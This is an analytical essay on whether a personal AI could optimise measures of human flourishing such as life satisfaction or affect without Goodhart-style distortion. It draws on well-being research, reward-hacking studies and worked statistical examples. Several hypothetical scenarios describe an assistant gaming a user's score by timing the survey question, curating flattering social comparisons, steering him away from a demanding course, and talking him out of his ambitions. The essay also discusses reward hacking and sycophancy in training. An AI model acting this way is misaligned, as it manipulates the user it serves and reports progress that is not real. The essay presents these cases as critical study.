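# Which measure of human flourishing could a personal AI optimise without distorting it?

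## What it means to measure flourishing and to optimise the measure

Flourishing is a person's life going well as a whole. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what that consists in, and over the last few decades psychologists and economists have tried to put numbers on it, mostly by asking people questions about their lives. Researchers use those numbers to describe people and populations. A personal AI is an assistant that serves one person over months or years, remembers them, and can advise and act for them. Its developers could use such a number as an optimisation target, the quantity that they train or instruct a system to make as high as possible. A measure can be good for describing a life but bad as a target, or the reverse.

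Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with her life from 0 to 10 every Sunday evening. She has been answering 6, and her assistant has instructions to raise the number. Her back hurts, and she has lost most of her friends because she works the evening shift. The assistant could find a physiotherapist, draft a request for different hours and put a regular dinner in her calendar, and four months later she would answer 7. Or it could move the question to Saturday morning, when she has just been for a run and looked through holiday photographs it picked out, and she would answer 7 that same week.

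The two 7s are identical as scores, so the Saturday plan looks much better if we compare only the resources each plan needs. But the Saturday 7 is a distortion, because the score rises without a matching rise in what it stands for. This is a Goodhart failure, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for because someone is optimising it. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

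To call the Saturday 7 false, though, one needs some idea of what a true 7 would be.

### Three accounts of a good life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a division that the philosopher Derek Parfit made standard in 1984.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Instruments derived from it measure affect, the pleasant and unpleasant feelings people have from moment to moment. On the Affect-Adjective Scale, for example, people rate how far they typically feel "pleased", "worried/anxious" and so on. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you thought best (writing a great novel, say) for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were plugged in. Nozick thought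 plugging in would be a big mistake, but an assistant with affect as its only target would have no reason to avoid it. Hedonists have replies, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing their view after only a brief look at the thought experiment. One reply, that people get most pleasure when they aim at something else, also raises a problem for an assistant that tries to optimise pleasure directly.

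On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want or, in a close variant, what they value. The person on the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so that desire is unfulfilled. Economists took to these theories because they can infer preferences from choices but cannot observe feelings. However, desires can be manufactured. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that causes a strong craving every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, and going without it hurts. If every satisfied desire counts, the addict benefits every day by taking the drug. Most desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to desires that would survive full information. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of desire fulfilment in which people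 list the six most important things they want in life and rate how far they are fulfilling each. The paper treats life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, as a separate type of well-being, but in its data life satisfaction correlated at 0.93 with people's satisfaction with how far their desires were fulfilled.

Objective list theories say that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this élitist. Defenders can reply that autonomy may go on the list too, or that a good counts only when the person also takes some pleasure in it. Most of the longer instruments belong to this family. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) uses a 12-item profile with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Scales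 of basic psychological needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) fit this family best, and so do measures of capabilities, the real opportunities a person has to do or be something they have reason to value. Oddly, researchers usually measure these objective goods by asking people about them. One scale of eudaimonia, the Greek-derived name for flourishing as a person, includes the item "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential". The item concerns an achievement, but the score records the person's opinion of that achievement, which an assistant can influence.

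People who do well on one account of well-being tend to do well on the others, so the choice of family may not matter much for describing a population. In three online studies with 1,213 participants, mostly from Britain and the United States, Margolis and colleagues compared five types of well-being and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.79 after correcting for random error. The choice matters more for an optimiser, because no assistant was steering those participants toward a high score on any of the five. Margolis and colleagues imagine an underachieving sitcom enthusiast who feels wonderful nearly all the time but has very little friendship or creative work. Such people are uncommon in a survey sample, but an assistant that optimised pleasant feeling for five years could produce them.

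### What an instrument has to get right

An instrument is a set of questions and scoring rules that turns a person's account of their well-being into a number. Its reliability is how consistent that number is. Researchers test this by asking the same people again when little has changed, or by asking the same thing in different words, and checking whether the answers agree. Margolis and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for life satisfaction, 0.92 to 0.96 for affect and 0.77 to 0.79 for eudaimonia, where 1 means no random error. When 188 people filled in the desire questionnaire again after two weeks, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.78.

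Those figures are respectable, but they come from comparing people with one another, and people's lives differ a lot. A personal AI has the harder task of telling which of several actions did one person more good, when a single piece of advice seldom changes a life by much. Random variation in the answers that barely affects a ranking of a thousand people can hide the difference between two days in one person's life.

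Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the thing it is named after. A perfectly repeatable questionnaire can still fail here. Margolis and colleagues checked whether high well-being scores went together with socially desirable responding, the habit of giving answers that make one look good. They did, for all five types, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.49. Part of a high score may therefore be good manners. (Or people whose lives go well may simply describe themselves more favourably, and more accurately. A correlation cannot settle which.)

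Measurement invariance means that an instrument works the same way in different groups. Psychologists test it at three levels, and an invented example shows what each level allows. Suppose researchers ask people in countries A and B the same three questions about satisfaction, and every answer equals a starting point plus some multiple of the person's real satisfaction.

*Configural* invariance means that the three questions all reflect one underlying thing in both countries. If people in B read one of them as a question about their family's standing, configural invariance fails, and there is no common quantity to compare. If it holds, researchers can say that satisfaction has the same structure in both countries, but they cannot yet compare any numbers.

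*Metric* invariance also requires the multiple to be the same, so one more point of real satisfaction raises the answers equally in A and B. Researchers can then compare changes and associations, such as whether a course of therapy raised satisfaction more in A than in B.

Ranking countries by their averages requires *scalar* invariance, which means that the starting point is the same too. Suppose modesty lowers every answer in B by one point. Someone whose real satisfaction is 7 then answers 7 in A and 6 in B. Changes can still be compared fairly, but the gap between the two countries' averages would be wrong by a full point.

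An assistant that compares its user only with her own past avoids some of these problems. But if her standards shift between January and June, her scores from those months are as hard to compare as scores from two different countries.

### Reward, goal or check

Developers can put a well-being score to work in three places, and the pressure on the score differs in each.

A measure of flourishing can be the reward in training. Developers repeatedly adjust a model so that its outputs score higher, and since nobody can observe the real objective directly, they score a proxy that is quick and easy to collect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes what usually happens. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Under strong optimisation, the model then starts to produce kinds of output that the evaluator's own training data barely covered, and the score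 comes to depend mostly on superficial marks of quality. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users after a round of training that gave weight to their thumbs-up ratings. Habits a model learns this way affect every user, including those who never answer a survey.

The measure can be a goal the assistant pursues while running, as in the Sunday case. The assistant sees the number, knows when the question will be asked, and can plan around both. The pressure depends on how many options it considers and how much it can do without being asked.

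The measure can also be an evaluation metric, which developers compute afterwards to compare versions or detect problems. This puts the least pressure on the measure, because the assistant never works toward it. Some pressure remains, because a company that tests twenty versions and ships the one with the best well-being figures has itself optimised those figures.

Proposals to build AI around flourishing don't always separate measuring flourishing from optimising the measure. VanderWeele and Teubner want developers to train language models to direct people toward the six domains, and also want flourishing benchmarks for evaluating those models. They grant that any such metric will be imperfect but think an attempt is better than the status quo. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, are more cautious. They offer their metrics for appraisal and for monitoring after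 deployment, and say they are not proposing a ready-made universal reward function, although the same paper also says flourishing should be a "governing objective function" for AI. They place their work near "positive alignment", the proposal to build AI that supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* lists measuring AI's effects, training models and deploying them as separate tasks, and warns against confusing any measure of well-being with well-being itself. That seems right, because a measure can be good enough to show that someone is doing badly and still be a poor target for strong optimisation.

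### Four ways a score and a life come apart

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort these failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, and note that they often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the score is the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest score favours lucky errors as well as good outcomes. Suppose the assistant tries a different weekend plan every week for a year, then repeats the one that preceded its user's highest score. That plan is probably decent, but the score also reflects luck, such as sunny weather or a win for her team. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. These claims are compatible.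 The correction shows how far to discount the winning plan's score, but it can't recover information hidden by the noise, such as whether the runner-up was better.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Across ordinary lives, people who feel less distress generally live better. But an assistant that drove distress toward zero would end up advising against the new job and the difficult conversation, and perhaps against sitting with a dying parent. Hardly anyone in the original data lived that way, so nobody has checked whether distress that low still goes with a good life. The relationship can fail because the formula was always too simple and only looked adequate in the middle of the range, or because the world works differently at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* likens the problem to extrapolating beyond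 one's data and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, since the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart arises when a measure correlates with the goal but changing the measure doesn't advance the goal. Suppose people who write long, warm diary entries report better lives because good friends give them both a better life and something to write about. An assistant that prompts for longer entries will get them without improving people's lives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent example for chatbots, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Metric manipulation, the bluntest form in Manheim and Garrabrant's list, means setting the number directly and leaving everything else alone, and moving the question to Saturday morning comes very close to that.

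Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. An assistant could game a flourishing score in a similar way if training has left it pursuing the score for its own sake. It might, for example, steer its user away from the one friend who makes her look harder at her life. The user can game the score too. If every low answer brings a string of earnest suggestions, she will learn to say 8. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for such strategies, and cautioned that its results might no longer hold once models were. That assumption should not be carried over to the assistants of 2026.

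### Picking the best of 1,000 actions

The regressional kind is the mildest of the four, and simple enough to put numbers on. Write

score = true benefit + error

and let the assistant choose among 1,000 possible actions. The true benefit of each is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is another such draw, independent of the benefit. The assistant takes the action with the highest score.

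Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score at about 4.6. True benefit accounts for half of the total variance, so the expected true benefit is half the winning score, about 2.3, and the other half is luck. Choosing by score is still much better than picking an action at random, which would bring 0 on average. An assistant that could see the true benefits directly would get 3.2.

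If the error's standard deviation rises to 3, which may be more realistic when a single action changes a life only slightly, the variance of the scores is 1 + 9 = 10 and their standard deviation is about 3.16. The winning score rises to about 10.2, but benefit now accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the true benefit falls to about 1.0. Judged by score, the assistant with the worse measure appears to be doing more than twice as well as the other, although its user is getting less than half as much benefit.

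So far, noise wastes effort but hurts nobody. This depends on the error being unrelated to the benefit, and with flattery, for example, the two might clearly be related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. For normal variables, the benefit's share of the score becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the benefit, b that of the error and c the covariance between them. The paper states this result for cases where the benefit varies more than the error, and there the share is always positive. Ordinary algebra for normal variables gives the same expression when the error varies more, but the share can then be negative. If the standard deviations are still 1 for the benefit and 3 for the error, and the actions that most inflate the answer tend to be bad for the person, with a correlation of −2/3, then the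 highest-scoring of 1,000 actions scores about 7.9 and leaves her 1.3 worse off than a random action would.

Assuming normal distributions is also generous, because they make extreme errors very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is distributed this way, but height is not. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the benefit, and the possible benefit has no upper limit, then the expected benefit keeps rising as the assistant demands higher scores. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the benefit's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected benefit falls back to the average over all actions, which is what the assistant would get by choosing at random. This happens because the score is the sum of benefit and error, and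 an extremely high score is then nearly always due to a large error.

In a crude example, both standard deviations are again 1, but each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a trick that scores 20 and does nothing for the person.

| Actions considered | Average winning score | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

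A trick has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being among 100 candidates and is close to certain to be among 10,000. You can't tell from the score column when to stop adding candidates.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a similar rise and fall when the benefit has a ceiling and the error follows a power law (one kind of heavy tail). They distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it does harm. By their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, if score and goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, selecting one action in 1,000 would require about 0.9999995, which no questionnaire will achieve.

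El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender system in which a simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but the user's requests drift toward whatever they have already consumed. The developers' score represents the taste correctly but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8, about as high as that between the closest pair among the five types of well-being that Margolis and colleagues compared. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while another version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as only suggestive, which is fair because the model has one user and represents taste with a single number. But the failure occurs because the system changes the person whose answers it depends on, and a personal AI does this by design.

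Developers commonly try to limit the damage by penalising a model in training for drifting from its original behaviour, with the drift measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this protects very little when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost always, very rarely produce an output with an extremely high score, and so raise its average score without limit for almost no penalty. They did find that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring, but those models graded text rather than flourishing, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and benefit are independent in practice.

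Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises making rare outputs common more heavily, and prove that this keeps the score within finite limits. They also show that the largest of n draws grows as (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and smaller for heavier ones. Going from 1,000 draws to a million doubles the logarithm, so the largest draw grows by a factor of about 1.4 when θ is 2 and 4 when θ is ½. Choosing the best of a limited number of draws therefore can't inflate the score without end, but this limit applies only to the score, not to the benefit.

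Kwa and colleagues name a simpler remedy, a reward with an upper bound. Most well-being questionnaires already have one, such as the 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. A bound rules out the runaway case but doesn't help with the Saturday case. A life worth 5 that is scored 5 points too high gets the same maximum score as a life worth 10, so the assistant can't tell from the score which it has produced.

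The remaining thing to adjust is how hard the assistant optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed and imperfect objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough system ends up doing worse than one that knows nothing and achieves nothing, but limiting its capability by the right amount makes the results both safe and valuable. The table above shows the same pattern on a small scale, with its best row at 100 actions. The right limit depends on how common the tricks are, which somebody would have to find out for a real person and a real questionnaire.

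### Four questions for any measure

All of this comes down to four things to ask of life satisfaction, affect, psychological needs, flourishing profiles and capabilities alike.

A measure of flourishing has construct validity if it tracks a good life, and whether it does will depend partly on which philosophical family one finds convincing. The measure should also mean the same thing across cultures, because an assistant sold in sixty countries uses it in all of them, whether or not anyone has tested for scalar invariance. Finally, it should respond when life improves. A score can be reliable and valid and still barely change when someone's back stops hurting. In that case, the differences in score between one action and the next are nearly all error, as in the example with 10.2 and 1.0.

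We should also ask how an AI could most easily raise the measure without improving the person's flourishing. Psychologists have had less cause to ask this, because in an ordinary survey nobody with daily access to the respondents is trying to raise their answers. An optimiser will tend to find the easiest way whether or not anyone has asked about it. For the Sunday question, that was changing one calendar entry.

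## The case for life satisfaction

The most direct way to find out whether someone's life is going well is to ask them and let them decide what counts. Someone who gave up a lot of family life for a career can be very satisfied, and so can someone who did the reverse. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes the usual objection to objective lists, that people weight the parts of their lives differently and an uncontroversial list of the important parts is hard to draw up.

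The psychologist Ed Diener built the best-known life satisfaction questionnaire, and the economist Richard Layard wants governments to judge their policies by life satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve people's lives, also recommends life satisfaction scores in *The measurement of wellbeing*. People often confuse the value question of which account of well-being to accept with the factual question of how much a particular change raises well-being on that account. The paper separates the two, and the institute prefers to answer the factual question with survey data rather than intuition.

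Life satisfaction is an attractive measure for a personal AI because each user's answers would reflect that user's own priorities, so developers would not have to decide whether friendship matters more than savings. An assistant with targets in six domains might keep suggesting dinner parties to someone who is content with solitude, while one that used life satisfaction would have no reason to.

### The questionnaire, the ladder and the WELLBY

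*Measuring Subjective and Psychological Well-Being* (Diener and Biswas-Diener, 2008) includes Diener's five-statement Satisfaction With Life Scale and a scoring guide. The first three statements concern life now, starting with "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". The last two concern life so far, ending with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 and add up the ratings, so totals run from 5 to 35. A total of 20 is neutral, 26 to 30 means satisfied, and above 30 means extremely satisfied.

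Large surveys often have room for only one question about life satisfaction. The Cantril ladder asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Gallup asks this question in more than 140 countries every year, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives, all things considered. These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) reports that the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale correlated with the ladder at 0.62 and 0.66 in Diener's original 1985 study.

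To compare a small lasting improvement with a large brief one, researchers need a unit that includes time. Happier Lives Institute's *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY* (2025) defines one WELLBY as one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale, for one person, for one year. Alice gains one WELLBY if she goes from 3 to 4 for a year, or from 3 to 5 for six months. The World Happiness Report (2021), which Layard co-edited, sums well-being over all the years a person lives, though economists dispute whether such scores can be added up. One point is a lot to expect from an assistant. In the Japanese survey behind *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan*, the standard deviation of people's answers was 2.34, so a one-point gain is more than two fifths of a standard deviation.

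Weighting life satisfaction by how long it lasts should protect against brief boosts, because an afternoon at 9 adds almost nothing to the total. But surveys don't ask people every hour. If they ask once a year, each answer counts for the whole year, so a boost that lasts one afternoon can count as a good year if it falls on the survey date.

### How closely the answers follow a life

Life satisfaction scores are mostly stable over time, as judgements of a whole life should be. Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, gave the five-item scale to 4,999 people in Leipzig twice, six years apart. The average was 27.0 both times, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. Earlier studies with gaps of a year or less had found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. The single question is noisier. Lucas puts its reliability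 between about 0.67 and 0.75, and in one study he describes, answers given at the start and end of an hour-long interview correlated at only 0.62.

The measurement error is large for a single user. In Leipzig the scale had a standard deviation of 5.2 and an internal consistency of 0.88, which implies an error of about 1.8 points in a single score and about 2.5 points in the difference between two scores. A person's total would therefore have to move by about 5 points before we could be reasonably sure that their satisfaction had changed. That is a full band in Diener's scoring guide, for example from "slightly satisfied" to "satisfied".

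People who know someone well can partly judge how satisfied that person is with life. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) had 20,886 Estonians rate themselves and had someone close to each of them, usually a partner, rate them too. The two ratings of life satisfaction correlated at 0.48. After correcting for error and for each rater's bias, the researchers estimated that satisfaction stays fairly stable over about ten years (0.70) and that personality traits predict it with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90. This doesn't prove that personality fixes satisfaction, since people also shape their circumstances to suit their traits. Still, it suggests that ordinary help may change the score only a little, and an assistant under pressure to change it will try other methods.

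Satisfaction ratings also predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used decades of annual surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to show that people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted a house move, separation, job change or hospital stay in the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely the event. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted the event better than income, education, family size and other social and economic facts combined, though often by a small margin. Because people were rating parts of their lives, these results support asking for numerical ratings in general more than they support asking about life satisfaction overall. For overall life satisfaction, Lucas cites evidence that low scores predict suicidal behaviour. The evidence on mortality is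 mixed. The review *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate* describes a Canadian study of 73,904 people in which the very dissatisfied had a 70 per cent higher risk of dying, and a German study in which the link disappeared after researchers adjusted for self-rated health and physical activity.

Diener, Inglehart and Tay (2012), in *Theory and Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, conclude that scores respond to changes in people's lives, with systematic patterns before, during and after major events. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In Leipzig, people whose anxiety fell tended to become more satisfied (the two changes correlated at −0.30), but changes in bodily pain correlated with changes in satisfaction at just 0.09. If an assistant found its user a good physiotherapist, the user's score might not noticeably change.

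Part of the explanation may be adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to drift back toward its earlier level after an event. Marriage is the usual example, while people who lose their jobs often recover less completely. The picture is similar for age and illness. Puvill, Lindenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of physical and mental health on life satisfaction in old age*, note that the link between poor health and low satisfaction is less straightforward than people assume. In Leipzig, satisfaction among participants who were over 70 at the start fell by less than one point out of 35 in six years.

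Adaptation can be good news, if people find new pleasures and learn to manage an illness, but it can also mean that they have stopped hoping for what they lost. The score is the same in both cases. Another problem is that improvements that fade add few WELLBYs, so an optimiser would add more by permanently changing what the person expects.

### The same scale in 65 countries

In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) tested Diener's five statements on 56,968 people in 65 countries and 40 languages. They split the sample into 72 national groups rather than 65 because some countries had surveys in more than one language. The five answers reflected a single underlying factor in every group (configural invariance). Each answer was also related to that factor equally strongly across groups, or very nearly so (metric invariance). Researchers can therefore reasonably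 compare how closely money is related to satisfaction in Ghana and in Norway.

Comparing the two countries' averages requires scalar invariance, and the full test failed badly. When Swami and colleagues required every item to have the same starting point in every group, the main index of fit fell by 0.108, while the permitted fall is about 0.010. They still report partial scalar invariance, which lets some items' starting points differ, in all but three groups. An earlier review by Emerson and colleagues found that 10 of 11 eligible studies, most of which compared only a few countries, did not reach scalar invariance. The new result looks much better mainly because partial invariance is an easier standard to meet.

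The traditional test requires all the starting points to be equal at once, so one awkward translation can make it fail, and with 72 groups and five items there is bound to be one. The alignment method starts from the configural model, lets the groups differ, and searches for the solution in which each item's multiple and starting point vary as little as possible from group to group. It then shows which items and groups depart most from the common pattern. Using it as a guide, Swami and colleagues dropped Iraq, Nigeria and the Arabic-language sample from the United Arab Emirates, kept the first and third statements as anchors, and let the other three vary freely from group to group. The comparison of national averages therefore rests on two statements, "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life".

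This procedure is sensible because exact equality across so many groups is unrealistic, but the anchors are not especially reliable. Under the alignment method, the starting point of the first statement matched in only 38 of the 72 groups, fewer than for any other item, although that statement did well on other criteria. All five items passed at both levels in just seven groups. "The conditions of my life are excellent" caused the most problems, perhaps because people in some places think one can be satisfied with conditions that are less than excellent.

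The evidence is better for comparing a user with his own past. Hinz and colleagues found that the scale passed tests for every level of invariance across the six years of their study. However, if a user's standards changed in a way that moved all five answers together, the scale would still pass those tests, and the shift would look like a real change in satisfaction.

### What people picture at the top of the ladder

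One problem with the ladder is that its image and wording prompt people to think about power and money. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,581 British adults each received one of five versions of the question at random and described what the top of the scale meant. With the original wording, 17.3 per cent of the words they used concerned power or money. Removing the ladder image cut this to about 11 per cent, and removing the words "bottom" and "top" as well cut it to 7 per cent. When 10 stood for "the most harmonious life for you", the share was about 5 per cent, and people wrote more about relationships and balance.

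Most of the words participants used about the original ladder still had nothing to do with power or money, and all the participants were British. Even so, the wording changes what an optimiser would pursue. If a user takes "the best possible life" to mean "the richest", an assistant that tries to raise her score on the ladder has a reason to recommend that she work overtime.

Nilsson and colleagues also asked people which rung they would like to be on. The average was 8.4, and fewer than a third chose 10. This matters little in a survey, but an assistant told to push the number as high as possible would continue past the point where most people want to stop.

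### An engineer who answers 5

Suppose a 38-year-old structural engineer rates his life at 5 out of 10. He wanted to design bridges but spends his days checking other people's designs for car parks. His AI assistant has instructions to raise that rating. It could help him find a better job, but that might take a year and might fail. The alternatives below are invented, but each relies on a research finding about how people answer such questions.

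The crudest method is to choose when to ask, for instance on the Friday before a holiday. Defenders can fairly reply that a person's mood affects the answer much less than psychologists once thought. Early experiments found enormous effects, but with only about 11 people per condition. Lucas reports that nine replications with much larger samples found an effect of around 0.15 standard deviations, and that a study of almost a million Americans found no effect of the weather. Given the spread of answers in Japan, 0.15 standard deviations is about a third of a point, so the full point gained by the Saturday question in the earlier example was too high. In one large survey, asking about politics just before the life satisfaction question noticeably lowered people's answers, but putting a neutral question in between removed the effect.

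An assistant can do more than an experimenter, though, because it can ask again. If the single question has a reliability of 0.7 and the same spread, each answer has an error of about 1.3 points. If those errors are independent, asking ten times and recording only the highest answer would add about 2 points without any change in the engineer's life. The recorded answers would be well above answers collected on random days. If he were still dissatisfied with his work, he would probably also keep applying for other jobs, since Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that dissatisfied people tend to leave their jobs. Developers can prevent most of this inflation by asking the question on a fixed schedule that the assistant can't change.

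A subtler method would be to change his comparisons. The assistant could stop showing him posts from the university friend who does design bridges, and pass on more news about engineers who have lost their jobs. This could well raise his life satisfaction, at least until he next met his old classmates. In the study by Swami and colleagues, the strongest correlate of life satisfaction was how financially secure people felt relative to others their age, which explained about a tenth of the differences between individuals. The engineer would rate his relative security higher without any change in his pay. His answer on the ladder would probably rise more than his answer to a question about harmony, because ladder scores are more closely tied to how people see their social rank.

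A defender could say that his old comparisons were the distorted ones, if his feed showed him only the five most successful people he had ever met. That may be true, and showing him a fair sample of his classmates would then be a service. But the score gives the assistant no reason to prefer a fair sample to a flattering one. (When one system does this for millions of people, it also affects what they all compare themselves with.)

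The assistant could also talk him out of unpleasant things that are worth doing. Suppose a two-year evening course in bridge design would lower his satisfaction by one point while it lasted, then raise it by half a point for twenty years. That is a net gain of 8 WELLBYs over his life (10 minus 2). An assistant that works toward this year's average would count only the 1-point loss and suggest a relaxing hobby. His scores would look normal, steady and slightly higher than they would have been during the course. To detect the problem, developers would have to look at what he didn't start, for example by comparing him with similar users whose assistants had no such target.

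Defenders can answer that the problem is the short horizon, since the lifetime WELLBY does count the twenty good years. Diener and Biswas-Diener similarly advise people with slightly low scores not to worry if their lives are improving and they are optimistic. This answer works as long as the benefit lasts. But if he adapts to the course's benefits and the half point is gone after three years, its lifetime total is −0.5, and a consistent defender has to accept that he should skip the course. Anyone who thinks his life would be better because he would be designing bridges, even if he ended up no more satisfied, is relying on a different account of flourishing.

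That leaves his aspirations. Replication Index's *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) defines well-being as the match between a person's actual life and their ideal life, and the first statement in Diener's scale covers almost exactly that. Suppose the engineer's answer is 10 minus the gap between the life he wants and the life he has. He wants a 9 and has a 4, so he answers 5. A better job that raised his life to 6 would raise his answer to 7. Lowering what he wants to 7 would have the same effect, and would be easier for the assistant, which talks to him every day but has little influence over who hires bridge designers. Without saying anything false, it could mention how few people get to do such work, praise his steadiness, and ask whether ambition has ever made him happy.

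This is much harder to detect than a well-timed question. His answers would be high on random days too. He would stop applying for jobs, so his behaviour would be consistent with his score, and his wife might well confirm that he seemed more content. The change might show up in the items about the past. If his agreement with "So far, I have gotten the important things I want in life" rose sharply within two months in which he had gotten nothing new, what he wanted had probably changed. That would be weak evidence, because it would come from one person's answers to one noisy item.

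Defenders reply that people are entitled to change their minds. Diener and Biswas-Diener suggest that someone with a persistently low score might ask whether to change their expectations, if the circumstances can't be changed. Plenty of people are better off for having given up an ambition, and it would be odd for an account that respects a person's own criteria to insist on the ones he held at 25. This reply is convincing when the person revises his own standards, but much less so when the assistant revises them to raise his score, because the case for life satisfaction was that nobody else's standards would be imposed on him. Diener, Inglehart and Tay list how standards influence scores among the questions that still need work before governments rely on these measures. The question is more pressing for an assistant that talks to a person every day, because it has more opportunity than a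 government to change his standards.

A separate record of what he wants would help. Before the assistant started work, he could list six desires, as in Margolis and colleagues' questionnaire, and somebody could keep the list. If he made a new list a year later and "design a bridge" was missing, somebody could at least ask him why.

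## The case for felt experience

The engineer's answers recorded what he thought of his life on the few occasions when somebody asked. They left out how he felt on an ordinary Tuesday, when he was bored until six and then laughed all through dinner. In 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for the pleasure and pain in hours like those. His followers hold that a life goes well if its hours feel good, whatever the person later thinks of it.

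The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave researchers a way to measure felt experience. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's happiness over a period as the average of their utility at each moment. Each moment has a place on a single scale from bad to good, where zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The result is "objective" only in that a fixed rule combines the person's reports, which are themselves subjective.

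In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis estimate that people live through about 20,000 moments in a waking day and that nearly all of them disappear. When somebody asks how a holiday was, we answer from the little that remains. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens raptly to a long symphony until a scratch on the disc makes a shocking noise near the end. The listener still had half an hour of pleasure, and the scratch ruined only the memory of it, although people say that such an ending ruined the experience.

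Affect is an attractive measure for a personal AI because it responds faster than any other measure of flourishing. In the Leipzig study, changes in bodily pain hardly showed up in people's satisfaction with life, but someone whose back stops hurting feels better the same afternoon. Affect is also the easiest measure for an assistant to influence, since any message the assistant sends can change how the user feels.

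### What people remember of pain

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reviews the experiments behind the claim that people misremember how they felt. In one, people watched sixteen short films without a plot, half pleasant (a coral reef) and half horrible (an amputation). Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt each second, then rated the film as a whole. The average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted these overall ratings well, with mean correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. After the researchers accounted for that average, a film's length made almost no difference to its rating. Psychologists call these two findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

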